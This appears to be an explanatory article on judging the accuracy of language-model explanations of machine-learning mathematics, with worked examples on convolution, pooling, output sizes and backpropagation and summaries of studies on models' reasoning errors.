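# Accuracy of language-model explanations of machine-learning mathematics

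## What counts as an accurate explanation of machine-learning mathematics?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its theory uses mostly linear algebra, calculus and probability. Students and programmers now often ask about this mathematics using a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text that writes replies by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. The replies usually combine prose and formulas. Judging their accuracy takes some care, because a reply can give the right number but state the wrong rule, and a formula that is correct in one textbook can be wrong in the notation of another.

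### The basic vocabulary

A neural network is a function built from many small, similar units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and another number called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) write this as σ(wᵀx + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. One popular activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and a bias of 1, the total is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

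A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Stacking the neurons' weights as the rows of one rectangular array W gives a formula for the whole layer, σ(Wx + b). The shape of an array is its size in each direction. A layer with three inputs and two neurons has a W of shape 2 × 3, meaning two rows and three columns. (Convolution and pooling, two operations common in image processing, work on small windows of the input.)

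Training a network means choosing its weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, so a smaller loss is better. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes and the others stay fixed. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (Parr and Howard, 2018) gives the example of 3x²y, whose gradient is [6yx, 3x²]. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a short way against its slope, replacing w with w − η × gradient, where η is the step size. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute the gradient, applies the chain rule from the output back to the input.

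Experts use some of these words loosely. Petersen and Zech note that "weights" often includes the biases, and that authors disagree about how many layers make a network "deep". An explanation is not wrong just because it follows one of these usages.

### Right answers and right explanations

An explanation can reach the right answer by the wrong rule, as in this constructed reply to a calculus question: "The derivative of x squared at 2 is 4, because you square x." The derivative of x² is actually 2x, which equals x² only at 0 and 2. A grader who checks only the final answer would give the reply full marks, but a student who used its rule at x = 3 in the next exercise would get 9 instead of 6.

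Answer accuracy is the share of questions whose final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning. Explanation accuracy is either the share of explanations in which every formula, step and statement is right, or the share of individual formulas, steps and statements that are right. If each of ten explanations contains ten statements, exactly one of which is false, explanation accuracy is 0% by the first measure and 90% by the second.

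Most tests of language models measure answer accuracy, which takes far less work than grading explanations. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a typical model response as a final answer surrounded by an explanation, and its benchmarks compare only the final answer with the key. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) collected both parts from 15 models on 90 statistics exam questions. They marked the answers to the 73 multiple-choice questions, and the models scored from 55% to 78%. They analysed the explanations for topics and vocabulary but did not grade them for truth. When they reviewed by hand the questions that at most one model had answered correctly, they also found two errors in one exam's answer key.

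Language models reach right answers through bad reasoning often enough that researchers have classified the cases. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 131 such cases from one small model into six types. Their example of "numerical coincidence" is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The largest type, with 34 cases, was using an algebraic step without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without checking whether x might be zero. The team then gave stronger models 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through flawed reasoning. The team chose the questions to provoke this failure, so the figures don't measure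 how often it happens in general.

Language models take more shortcuts on harder problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, numerical search or a half-remembered formula when the problem called for a derivation. On contest and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, models used such shortcuts in 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model. On easy textbook problems, the automatic judge flagged only 2.2% of solutions. Introductory questions about neural networks are probably closer to the easy set, so shortcuts are probably less common there, but a solution without shortcuts can still contain a wrong formula.

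Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that grades each step of a model's reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still ended in the correct answer. The gap can be much wider on olympiad problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues in which only 12.5% of the correct final answers from o1, a model released in 2024, came with a fully correct solution. These studies did not grade explanations of neural networks, so they are indirect evidence here. They do show that answer accuracy is not a substitute for explanation accuracy, and that no fixed adjustment converts one into the other.

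### Five kinds of fault

Faults in an explanation differ in what it takes to find and repair them. All the examples in this table are constructed.

| Fault | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formula error | "To lower the loss, set the new w to w + η × gradient" | The sign: a small step this way raises the loss |
| Misdescribed operation | "A neuron multiplies each input by its weight and passes on the largest product" | A neuron adds the products |
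| Garbled formula | "The derivative of x2 is 2x" | The exponent has dropped to the line |
| False statement in prose | "Gradient descent always finds the lowest possible loss" | It can stop at a point that is lowest only among its neighbours, or at no minimum at all |
| Misleading omission | "The new w is w − η × gradient", with nothing about the size of η | A large step can raise the loss |

The formula in the last row is correct, but whether a step lowers the loss depends on the step size. If the loss is w² and we start from w = 1, the loss is 1 and the gradient is 2. A step size of 0.1 gives w = 0.8 and a loss of 0.64, while a step size of 1.5 gives w = −2 and a loss of 4. Every explanation leaves something out, so an omission counts as a fault only when it would lead a reader who trusts the explanation to compute or conclude something false.

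Garbled formulas can be hard to tell from wrong ones. If σ(Wx + b) loses its σ, it becomes Wx + b, a well-formed formula for a different function. A reader who sees only the result cannot know whether the model wrote the wrong formula or software dropped the symbol before it reached the screen.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) documents cases of most of these faults. Scientists asked a model questions about their own papers and criticised its replies, and the team sorted the criticisms into 20 error patterns. In one reply the model wrote pₓ where the paper has pₐ(x, t), which made the equation unusable even though the surrounding text was broadly accurate. Another reply explained a diffractive optic by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, but left out diffraction, the principle the device works by.

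The schema has a separate category for answers that are correct but incomplete. When asked how engineers had characterised some microphones before deployment, the model correctly named the four types of measurement but omitted the calibration settings and test conditions. The experts judged that the answer would mislead without those details. Martin-Boyle and colleagues used Mixtral, a small model that was already old in 2026, so their work is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often current models make them. They also allowed one answer to have several labels, which is sensible for machine-learning explanations too, because one wrong idea can produce both a false sentence and a false formula.

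### Why conventions matter

Readers need to know what a formula's symbols mean before they can call it wrong, and correct sources use different conventions. Petersen and Zech write a list of inputs as a column and compute Wx + b before applying the activation function σ. Wesselink, Grooten and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, follow the major software frameworks and write the inputs as a row, so they compute xWᵀ + b, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Both formulas produce the same numbers, the first as a column and the second as a row.

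Mixing the two conventions can give a wrong result. Let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let both inputs be 1, and ignore the bias. Either book's formula gives 3 and 7. Someone who takes the row layout from one source and the untransposed W from the other computes xW and gets 4 and 6. Because this W is square, the shapes still fit and the mistake produces no warning.

Derivatives can also be laid out in different ways. Parr and Howard write a gradient as a row and mention that many papers use the transposed arrangement, called denominator layout. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses denominator layout, in which a derivative has the shape of whatever is in the denominator. The derivative of a single number with respect to a column is therefore a column. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) first states that it uses the same layout, then gives the derivative of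 WX with respect to a column X as Wᵀ. In Parr and Howard's layout, the same derivative is W. A student comparing the two texts would see a contradiction, but both answers are correct in their own layouts.

Some conventions change the numbers. Petersen and Zech average the loss over the training examples, whereas Wesselink and colleagues sum it. With 100 examples, the gradient of the sum is 100 times the gradient of the average, so a step size that works well for the average may be far too large for the sum.

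A grader can judge a formula only against stated definitions. If the question sets a convention, such as column vectors, the reply should follow it or state the change. If neither the question nor the reply states a convention, a fair test is whether some recognised convention makes all the reply's formulas true together. An explanation fails this test if one formula requires column vectors and another requires row vectors, even if each appears in a respectable textbook. Stricter graders could reasonably count the missing definition as a misleading omission, and graders who differ on this will report different accuracies for the same text.

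### Measuring how well a checker works

A checker may be a person, a program or another language model. Suppose an explanation contains 10 errors and a checker flags 8 passages, 6 of which are errors. Its precision, the share of its flags that are errors, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the errors that it flags, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Both measures matter because flagging every line would give perfect recall without showing where the errors are, while flagging only one obvious error would give perfect precision but miss the other nine.

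Ren and colleagues supply real counts. Experts had labelled 103 solutions as shortcuts and 190 as clean, and a panel of language models then judged the same solutions. It caught 63 of the 103 and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190. That is a recall of 61% and, with 95 flags in all, a precision of 66%. Precision also depends on how common the errors are, and the team had deliberately filled this sample with suspicious solutions. If a checker with the same hit and false-alarm rates read 1,000 solutions of which only 20 were bad, it would catch about 12 and wrongly flag about 165, for a precision near 7%. (The panel did better than that on easy problems, where it flagged only 2.2% of solutions in total.)

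Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a complete list of the real errors. Experts can compile one at some expense, but they may miss a few. Researchers can instead insert, or "seed", errors on purpose. If they seed 20 errors and a reader finds 14, the reader's recall on those errors is 70%. This result applies to natural errors only to the extent that the seeded ones resemble them, and a flipped sign in a clean formula may be much easier to spot than a plausible but false sentence that a model wrote by itself. Seeding also doesn't measure precision unless someone has first confirmed that the rest of the text is correct, because a reader who flags an unseeded line may have found a real error that nobody had noticed.

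### The learner as checker

In everyday use, the only person checking an explanation is often the one who asked for it. People mostly ask about things they do not yet understand, so they may miss errors. Someone who already knew that the derivative of x² is 2x would see what is wrong with the explanation "because you square x", but would have had little reason to ask for it.

Some errors are obvious to anyone. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined model-written feedback on statistics exams, includes an example in which the model invented birds and fishes for a question about dog and cat owners. According to the paper, convincingly worded wrong explanations are likely to do more lasting harm because they "silently" plant false concepts, and students are probably not used to receiving wrong information in the classroom. Several scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle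 and colleagues had the same worry about readers outside their fields. One was especially concerned about omissions, which readers can't notice unless they have read the source closely.

A learner can catch some errors with a pocket calculator. Between x = 3 and x = 3.001, the value of x² rises by 0.006001, which is a slope of about 6, so the derivative at x = 3 cannot be 9. But to think of this test, the learner must already know that a derivative is a slope, which may be exactly what they came to ask.

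## Where can explanations of convolution and pooling go wrong?

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, over its input and computes one number at each position. Networks that process images use such layers because a useful pattern, such as an edge, can appear anywhere in a picture. To compute each number, the layer multiplies each kernel weight by the input value it overlaps, then adds the products, as *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes. A learner can test many explanations of this arithmetic by hand with small numbers. The wrong rules in the examples below are constructed, except where a named model wrote them.

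### One input, five answers

Suppose a 3 × 3 input X has rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 0), and a 2 × 2 kernel K has rows (1, 0) and (2, −1). In the top-left position, the kernel covers (1, 2) and (0, 1), so the output is 1×1 + 2×0 + 0×2 + 1×(−1) = 0. One step to the right, it covers (2, 0) and (1, 3), which gives 2 + 0 + 2 − 3 = 1. Both lower positions give 3, so the full output has rows (0, 1) and (3, 3).

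Mathematicians call this operation cross-correlation. Their definition of convolution first turns the kernel by 180 degrees, so that its rows become (−1, 2) and (0, 1). Sliding the turned kernel over X gives (4, 1) and (3, 5). In symbols, the two definitions differ only in their signs:

- cross-correlation: Y(i, j) = Σ K(a, b) X(i + a, j + b)
- convolution: Y(i, j) = Σ K(a, b) X(i − a, j − b)

Both sums run over every row a and column b of the kernel.

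Deep-learning libraries compute cross-correlation and call it convolution. PyTorch's documentation describes *Conv2d*, its image layer, as a convolution but defines the output with the cross-correlation operator. The documentation for MindSpore, another library, does the same. Dumoulin and Visin explain in a footnote that the two operations are interchangeable when the network learns the kernel. With true convolution, training can arrive at the same weights rotated by 180 degrees, and the network computes the same outputs. The difference matters when a person supplies the weights, as in a textbook exercise.

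So either operation can be called convolution, but it is wrong to say that PyTorch's layer flips the kernel before sliding it. An explanation is also inconsistent if it defines convolution with the minus signs and then gives (0, 1), (3, 3) as the result for this example, even though the formula and the numbers are each right under some convention.

Some other procedures sound plausible but are wrong under both definitions. The last three rows of this table show their results for the same X and K.

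| Procedure | Output rows |
|---|---|
| Multiply overlapping entries and add (cross-correlation) | (0, 1), (3, 3) |
| Turn the kernel by 180 degrees first (convolution) | (4, 1), (3, 5) |
| Flip the kernel from left to right only | (4, 5), (1, 2) |
| Exchange the kernel's rows and columns | (4, −1), (1, 7) |
| Multiply window and kernel as matrices, then add the entries | (4, 6), (4, 5) |

Four of the five outputs have a 4 in the top-left corner. A learner who knew that the true convolution starts with 4 and checked only that corner would accept any of the three wrong procedures. The matrix procedure also gives the correct bottom-right entry. Checking the output size wouldn't reveal the errors either, because every output is 2 × 2.

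The matrix mistake is easy to make because "convolution is a matrix multiplication" is true in a different sense. Multiplying the top-left window by the kernel as matrices gives a whole array, with rows (5, −2) and (2, −1), where the layer should produce one number. In the correct version, Dumoulin and Visin write the input as one long column and build a large matrix, mostly zeros, in which each row holds the kernel weights for one position. For our example, the matrix has four rows and nine columns, and its first row is (1, 0, 0, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying this matrix by the column 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 3, 2, 1, 0 gives the correct outputs, 0, 1, 3 and 3. An explanation that mentions matrix multiplication without describing this large matrix leaves out information that a trusting reader needs.

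### The size of the output

Programmers need to know how large a layer's output will be, because the next layer has to fit it. The size depends on four whole numbers. The input is n values wide, the kernel is k values wide, and the kernel moves s places at a time, where s is called the stride. Many layers also add p zeros at each end of the input as padding.

The formula comes from counting positions. With padding, the input is n + 2p wide. When the kernel sits at the left edge, n + 2p − k places remain to its right. It can therefore make (n + 2p − k)/s moves, rounded down because it can't make part of a move. Adding the starting position gives

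output size = ⌊(n + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋, called the floor, mean rounding down. The same count applies to the height. Our 3 × 3 input with a 2 × 2 kernel, a stride of 1 and no padding gives 1 + 1 = 2 in each direction.

The table uses larger numbers to show how an explanation can leave out each part of the formula. The kernel is 7 wide, the padding is 3 and the stride is 2, and the inputs are 224 and 225 wide.

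| Rule | n = 224 | n = 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 112 | 113 |
| Without the +1 | 111 | 112 |
| Without the floor | 112.5 | 113 |
| With p in place of 2p | 111 | 111 |
| Rounding up, without the +1 | 112 | 112 |

The rule in the last row is the most likely to mislead. It gives the right size whenever the stride does not divide n + 2p − k exactly, so it works for every second input size with a stride of 2 and never with a stride of 1. It also resembles a correct shortcut. The web page *Convolutional Networks* notes that when the kernel width is odd and the padding is (k − 1)/2, the output size is n/s rounded up. That shortcut correctly gives 112 and 113 here. Someone who remembers only to round up could easily round the wrong fraction.

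Leaving the floor out of the output-size formula is less dangerous, because a result such as 112.5 outputs is obviously wrong. Human authors also leave it out, as in *An Equivalence of Fully Connected Layer and Convolutional Layer* (2017). The formula is still correct when the stride divides evenly, so whether a grader should call the missing floor a formula error or an omission depends on whether the surrounding text limits the formula to those cases.

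Explanations also sometimes miss that the floor in the output-size formula can mean part of the input is ignored. If the input is 6 wide, the kernel is 3 wide, the stride is 2 and there is no padding, the kernel fits at columns 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, and then it can't move again. Column 6 has no effect on the output, so "every pixel contributes to the output" is false for this layer. Rounding down also makes it impossible to recover the input size from the output size alone. In an example from Dumoulin and Visin, with a kernel of width 3, a stride of 2 and padding of 1, inputs of width 5 and 6 both produce outputs of width 3.

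Correct formulas for the output size can look different. PyTorch's formula puts the +1 inside the floor, which doesn't change the result, because a whole number can be added before or after rounding down. It also allows for dilation, the spacing between the input values that the kernel uses. With dilation d, it replaces n + 2p − k by n + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1. The two expressions are equal when d is 1. When d is 2, a kernel of width 7 spans 13 positions, and the output for n = 224 has size 109 instead of 112. The shorter formula is right only for undilated layers, an assumption that *Convolutional Networks* states explicitly. Omitting the factor of 2 before p is also correct if p stands for the total padding at both ends. The expression is then n + p − k, and p = 6 again gives 112.

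A long formula like PyTorch's is also easy to corrupt when copying. Software that extracts the documentation page as plain text can lose the fraction bar and the minus signs, so a subtraction on the page becomes "padding[0]dilation[0]", which looks like a product.

### Counting the weights

Drawings of convolution usually show a flat square sliding over a flat picture, but real inputs have several layers of values, called channels. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. To produce one output channel, a convolutional layer slides a separate slice of kernel weights over each input channel, moving all the slices together, then adds their results and usually a bias. A layer with 64 output channels needs 64 such stacks of slices.

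A convolutional layer with 3 input channels, 64 output channels and a 7 × 7 kernel has 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 weights. Adding one bias per output channel brings the total to 9,472 learned parameters. Biases are optional in PyTorch, so either figure can be correct if the explanation states whether it includes them.

Forgetting the input channels gives 64 × 7 × 7 = 3,136 weights, a third of the right number. The flat drawing makes this mistake more likely, and a black-and-white example can't reveal it, because both rules give the same count when there is only one input channel. Dumoulin and Visin illustrate the full rule with a layer that has two input channels, three output channels and 3 × 3 kernels. It has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights, but the faulty rule would give 27.

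The faulty rule is correct for depthwise convolution, though not for convolution in general. PyTorch lets the programmer divide the channels into groups, so that each output channel uses only the input channels in its own group. In a depthwise convolution, every input channel forms its own group, so each output channel needs just one slice. The number of output channels must be a multiple of the number of input channels. Our layer can't work this way because 64 is not a multiple of 3. A layer with 66 output channels could, and it would have 66 × 7 × 7 = 3,234 weights.

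Another possible mistake is to report the number of multiplications as the number of weights. The 224 × 224 image produces a 112 × 112 output, which has 12,544 positions. The layer uses the same 9,408 weights at every position, so it performs 9,408 × 12,544, or about 118 million, multiplications. A larger image would increase the number of multiplications without changing the number of weights.

### What pooling computes

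Pooling replaces each small window of values with one number, usually the largest value or the average. On X from the first example, with 2 × 2 windows moving one step at a time, max pooling gives (2, 3), (2, 3) and average pooling gives (1, 1.5), (1, 1.25). The output-size formula for convolution, without the padding term, also applies to pooling.

Most networks use pooling windows that don't overlap, and these can miss values at the edges of the input. If the 2 × 2 window moves two steps at a time, it fits on X only once, because ⌊(3 − 2)/2⌋ + 1 = 1. Max pooling then gives 2, although the largest value in X is 3, because the 3 is in the last column, outside the window. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, so it is wrong to say in general that it keeps the largest value in the input.

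Another tempting claim is that pooling layers learn weights, as convolutional layers do. Max and average pooling have nothing to learn. Adding either kind after the layer with 9,472 learned numbers leaves the total at 9,472. The confusion is understandable, since a convolution with a stride of 2 also shrinks its input and does have weights. (During training, gradients still pass back through a pooling layer to the weights before it.)

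Explanations can also misstate which dimensions pooling shrinks. Ordinary pooling treats each channel separately, so it reduces the height and width but not the number of channels. It doesn't always halve the height and width. For example, Dumoulin and Visin show that moving a 3 × 3 window one step at a time over a 5 × 5 input gives a 3 × 3 output.

Dumoulin and Visin's guide is a reputable source, but it describes all pooling as applying "a non-linearity" to each window, including average pooling, which is linear. An operation is linear if applying it to a sum gives the sum of the separate results, and likewise for multiples. For example, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1). Their averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, the average of (1, 1). Their maxima are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, but the maximum of (1, 1) is 1, so max pooling is non-linear. A model that repeated the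 guide's description would be wrong, and a grader who used the guide as an answer key would mark the error as correct.

### Does pooling make a network translation invariant?

An operation is translation invariant if moving a pattern within the input does not change the output. Dumoulin and Visin write that pooling provides "invariance to small translations of the input", and explanations for beginners often shorten this to "pooling makes the network translation invariant".

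A row of four numbers is enough to test the claim. Apply max pooling with windows of two that don't overlap:

- (5, 0, 0, 0) gives (5, 0).
- (0, 5, 0, 0) gives (5, 0).
- (0, 0, 5, 0) gives (0, 5).

The 5 moves one place each time. The first move leaves the output unchanged because the 5 stays inside its window, but the second moves it across a window boundary and changes the output. One place is the smallest possible shift, so the claim is false if it covers every small translation. It would be accurate to say "Pooling makes the output less sensitive to some small shifts."

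Pooling with one window over the whole row comes closer to the popular claim, since the maximum is 5 wherever the 5 is. But an earlier layer can still make the network's output depend on where a pattern is. For example, a convolution with kernel (1, 1) and a stride of 2 turns (5, 5, 0, 0) into (10, 0), whose maximum is 10. If we shift the input by one place to (0, 5, 5, 0), the convolution gives (5, 5), whose maximum is 5.

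People also call convolution itself "invariant" when it is "equivariant", meaning that when the input moves, the output moves with it. With kernel (1, 1) and a stride of 1, the input (0, 5, 0, 0, 0) gives (5, 5, 0, 0). Shifting the input one place to (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) shifts the output one place to (0, 5, 5, 0). Equivariance holds for a stride of 1 and away from the edges. Calling convolution invariant implies that a convolutional layer discards a pattern's position, when the layer preserves it.

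### Wrong sizes in model-written code

Researchers have measured models' mistakes about layer sizes in programs, where a wrong size often causes a crash. These measurements are indirect evidence about explanations, because a model may give the size formula correctly and still connect two layers that don't fit, or produce a working program from memory and then explain it wrongly. A wrong number in an explanation may also go unnoticed for longer, since it doesn't crash anything.

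In *How Do Large Language Models Perform in Deep Learning Code Generation?* (2026), Ma, Du and Li asked eight models to write programs that build neural networks, using 100 tasks and four ways of prompting. The models made more errors in fitting layers together than within single layers. A follow-up, *DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the earlier analysis covered 3,677 failures and that mismatched shapes accounted for 77.34% of the execution failures on average. This percentage is a share of the failures that occurred when a program ran, not of all programs, and it leaves out programs that ran but computed the wrong thing.

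The follow-up includes two such failures from Gemma-12B, a small model. One program took a 224 × 224 image and passed its results to a layer built for 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 numbers, but the layer received 512 × 28 × 28 = 401,408. Halving 224 five times gives 7, but halving it only three times gives 28. The program crashed when it used the layer, but the faulty number was in the earlier line that defined the layer. A written explanation can similarly give a plausible size that only a later paragraph contradicts.

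In the other program, one path through the network pooled a 28 × 28 array down to 14 × 14, while a second path convolved the original input and kept it at 28 × 28. Each path was valid by itself, but the program then tried to add their outputs, which had different sizes. The repair gave the convolution a stride of 2, so that it also produced a 14 × 14 array. The repaired layer still used "same" padding, which many explanations describe as keeping the output the same size as the input. In TensorFlow, which this program used, that description is correct for a stride of 1 but not for the repaired layer's stride of 2. PyTorch avoids the problem by allowing "same" padding only with a stride of 1.

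Ma, Wang and colleagues built a system to make such repairs. It looks up the library functions a task needs, then has a model draft the program. If the draft crashes because of a shape error, the system records the size of every array up to the crash and traces the problem back to the layer that caused it. It then hides the suspicious settings, gives the model the recorded sizes and asks it to fill the settings in again. When two paths don't match, it also supplies the output-size formula and checks the model's proposals against the required size. On the same 100 tasks, with six downloadable models and three libraries, the share of programs that ran was on average 85.3% higher, in relative terms, than with four simpler methods. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of supplying the formula. The team also points out that a program can run without being correct.

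Large or unusual numbers seem to make these settings harder for models to choose. According to Ma, Wang and colleagues, Deng, Xia and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Implicitly Learn Numeric Parameter Constraints in Data Science APIs?* that models did worse on uncommon inputs and complicated numerical relationships, including those of PyTorch's convolution layer. If explanations follow the same pattern, a model could explain the familiar 224 × 224 example well and fail on a size that few tutorials use.

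Shape errors make up a much smaller share of mistakes when researchers count other kinds too. *Deep-Bench* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 520 programming tasks, each with at least three tests, from public deep-learning projects. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed all the tests on 31% of the tasks. The benchmark divides a project into five stages, from preparing the data to evaluating the results, and GPT-4o did worst on constructing the network, at 26%. *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs for Deep Learning Code Generation with DL-Bench* (Daghighfarsoodeh, 2025) used a later version of the benchmark, on which the best of seven models, o3-mini, reached 36.9%.

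Three annotators examined GPT-4o's failures by hand and tabulated 421 bugs. Of these, 91 (about 22%) fall into the four categories that concern shapes, and another 18 are wrong algebraic calculations. The 22% doesn't contradict the 77%, which covers only failures at run time in programs that build whole networks. The 421 bugs also include misunderstood instructions, misused library functions and code that runs but gives wrong results, and many of the 520 tasks don't involve convolution or pooling. Leading models in late 2026 are far stronger than the ones in these studies, so neither study's failure rates should be applied to them.

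One of GPT-4o's documented failures resembles the formula errors that matter in explanations. The task was to compute a matrix that rotates an image, and the model's code put a minus sign in front of the sine in the upper-right entry. The failure was probably a clash of conventions. Many textbooks put the minus sign there, but the project's own code evidently uses the opposite convention. The test expected 0.7071, and the model's value was off by 1.4, about twice that number, which is what a reversed sign would produce. In a thesis, Daghighfarsoodeh instead attributes the failure to scaling, on the grounds that the model applied the horizontal scale factor only to the cosine. That diagnosis looks wrong, because the printed code multiplies a sine by that factor as well.

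## Where can explanations of backpropagation go wrong?

Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss for every weight, and a large network has millions of weights. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input. It is harder to explain correctly than convolution or pooling because every formula depends on how the author wrote the forward pass (the computation from input to output), and many wrong versions still produce arrays of the right shape. As before, the wrong rules below are made-up examples unless a source is named.

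### The recursion

Layer l takes the previous layer's outputs, aₗ₋₁, and computes its pre-activations zₗ = Wₗaₗ₋₁ + bₗ, then its activations aₗ = σ(zₗ). The error signal δₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to zₗ. For each neuron, it gives the rate at which the loss changes as that neuron's pre-activation changes.

Suppose we already know the error signal of the next layer. Raise the total of neuron j in layer l by a tiny amount h. Its activation rises by σ′(zⱼ)h, where σ′ is the slope of σ. Neuron i in the next layer multiplies that activation by the weight Wᵢⱼ, so its own total rises by Wᵢⱼσ′(zⱼ)h, and the loss changes by δᵢ times as much. Adding up these effects over all the neurons in the next layer and dividing by h gives

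δⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼδᵢ.

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) presents the rule in this form. The sum runs down a column of the next layer's weights, whereas the forward pass adds along a row. The version for whole layers therefore needs a transpose:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zₗ),

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The weight gradients follow from the same kind of argument. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ of layer l by h raises the total zᵢ by aⱼh, where aⱼ is an input to the layer, so the gradient for that weight is δᵢaⱼ. For the whole layer,

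- gradient for Wₗ = δₗ aₗ₋₁ᵀ
- gradient for bₗ = δₗ.

The recursion starts at the output layer. If that layer has no activation function and the loss is ½(ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction and y is the target, the layer's error signal is ŷ − y.

The next table lists the shape of each term for a layer with three inputs and two neurons that feeds a layer of four neurons.

| Term | Shape |
|---|---|
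| Inputs aₗ₋₁ | 3 × 1 |
| Weights Wₗ | 2 × 3 |
| bₗ, zₗ, aₗ, σ′(zₗ) and δₗ | 2 × 1 each |
| Next layer's weights Wₗ₊₁ | 4 × 2 |
| Next error signal δₗ₊₁ | 4 × 1 |
| Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁ | (2 × 4)(4 × 1) = 2 × 1 |
| Weight gradient δₗ aₗ₋₁ᵀ | (2 × 1)(1 × 3) = 2 × 3 |
| Bias gradient δₗ | 2 × 1 |

Backpropagation is fast because it reuses each error signal for the layer before it. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué, 2018) uses a small image network with 44,878 parameters. Finding each derivative separately would take on the order of 44,878 runs of the network, but backpropagation takes roughly the time of two. In exchange, it uses more memory, because it must store the activations from the forward pass for the backward sweep. An explanation that has backpropagation sweep through the network once for every weight leaves out the reuse that makes the method fast, even if all its derivatives are right.

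### One small network, several answers

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden neuron with a sigmoid activation, and one output neuron with no activation. Neither neuron has a bias. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. *Deep learning* (Epelbaum, 2017) gives its slope as σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Let the input be x = 2, the weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −1, and the target y = 0. The loss is ½(ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the network's output.

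In the forward pass, the hidden total is z = 0.5 × 2 = 1. The activation is a = σ(1) = 0.7311, and the prediction is ŷ = −0.7311. The backward sweep then gives:

- output error signal: −0.7311 − 0 = −0.7311
- hidden error signal: (−1) × (−0.7311) × σ′(1) = 0.7311 × 0.1966 = 0.14373
- gradient for w₁: 0.14373 × 2 = 0.2875

The gradient for w₂ is the output error signal times a, about −0.534. The table shows what other procedures give for w₁.

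| Procedure | Gradient for w₁ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The recursion above | 0.2875 | Correct |
| Take the sigmoid's slope at a instead of z | 0.3207 | Error |
| Leave out the slope | 1.4621 | Error |
| Multiply by the neuron's output instead of its input | 0.1051 | Error |
| Start from y − ŷ instead of ŷ − y | −0.2875 | Error, unless the update adds instead of subtracting |
| Change w₂ first, with a step size of 0.1, then use its new value | 0.2721 | Error |
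| Define the loss without the ½ | 0.5749 | Another convention |
| Give the output neuron a sigmoid too | −0.0280 | A different network |

Taking the sigmoid's slope at the activation instead of at z is the hardest of these errors to notice. Here it gives σ′(0.7311) = 0.2194 instead of σ′(1) = 0.1966, which is only 12% too large and has the right sign. But if w₁ were 5, z would be 10 and the true slope would be about 0.000045, while the mistaken slope would still be about 0.197, more than 4,000 times too large. An activation between 0 and 1 can never give a slope below 0.196, so a reader who trusted the faulty rule would conclude that sigmoid neurons never stop learning. Their true slopes are at most 1/4 and often close to zero. Multiplying many of these slopes can shrink the error signal to almost nothing in the early layers, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

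A formula or program that puts the activation into the slope function can be correct. Since a = σ(z), the slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) equals a(1 − a), and programmers often compute it that way to avoid evaluating the sigmoid twice. The code in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) passes the network's prediction, which is an activation, to a function named `sigmoid_prime`. This is correct if the function returns a(1 − a). Someone who copied the line but defined the function as σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) would make the 0.3207 mistake.

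With the ReLU, whether the same mistake changes the result depends on a convention. The ReLU's slope is 0 for negative totals and 1 for positive ones, but it is undefined at exactly 0, so software has to assign a value there. If that value is 0, taking the slope at the activation instead of the total gives the same result. Epelbaum and Boué both use 1. A neuron with a total of −3 has an activation of 0, so under their convention the mistake gives a slope of 1 instead of 0, and the neuron passes back a signal it should block.

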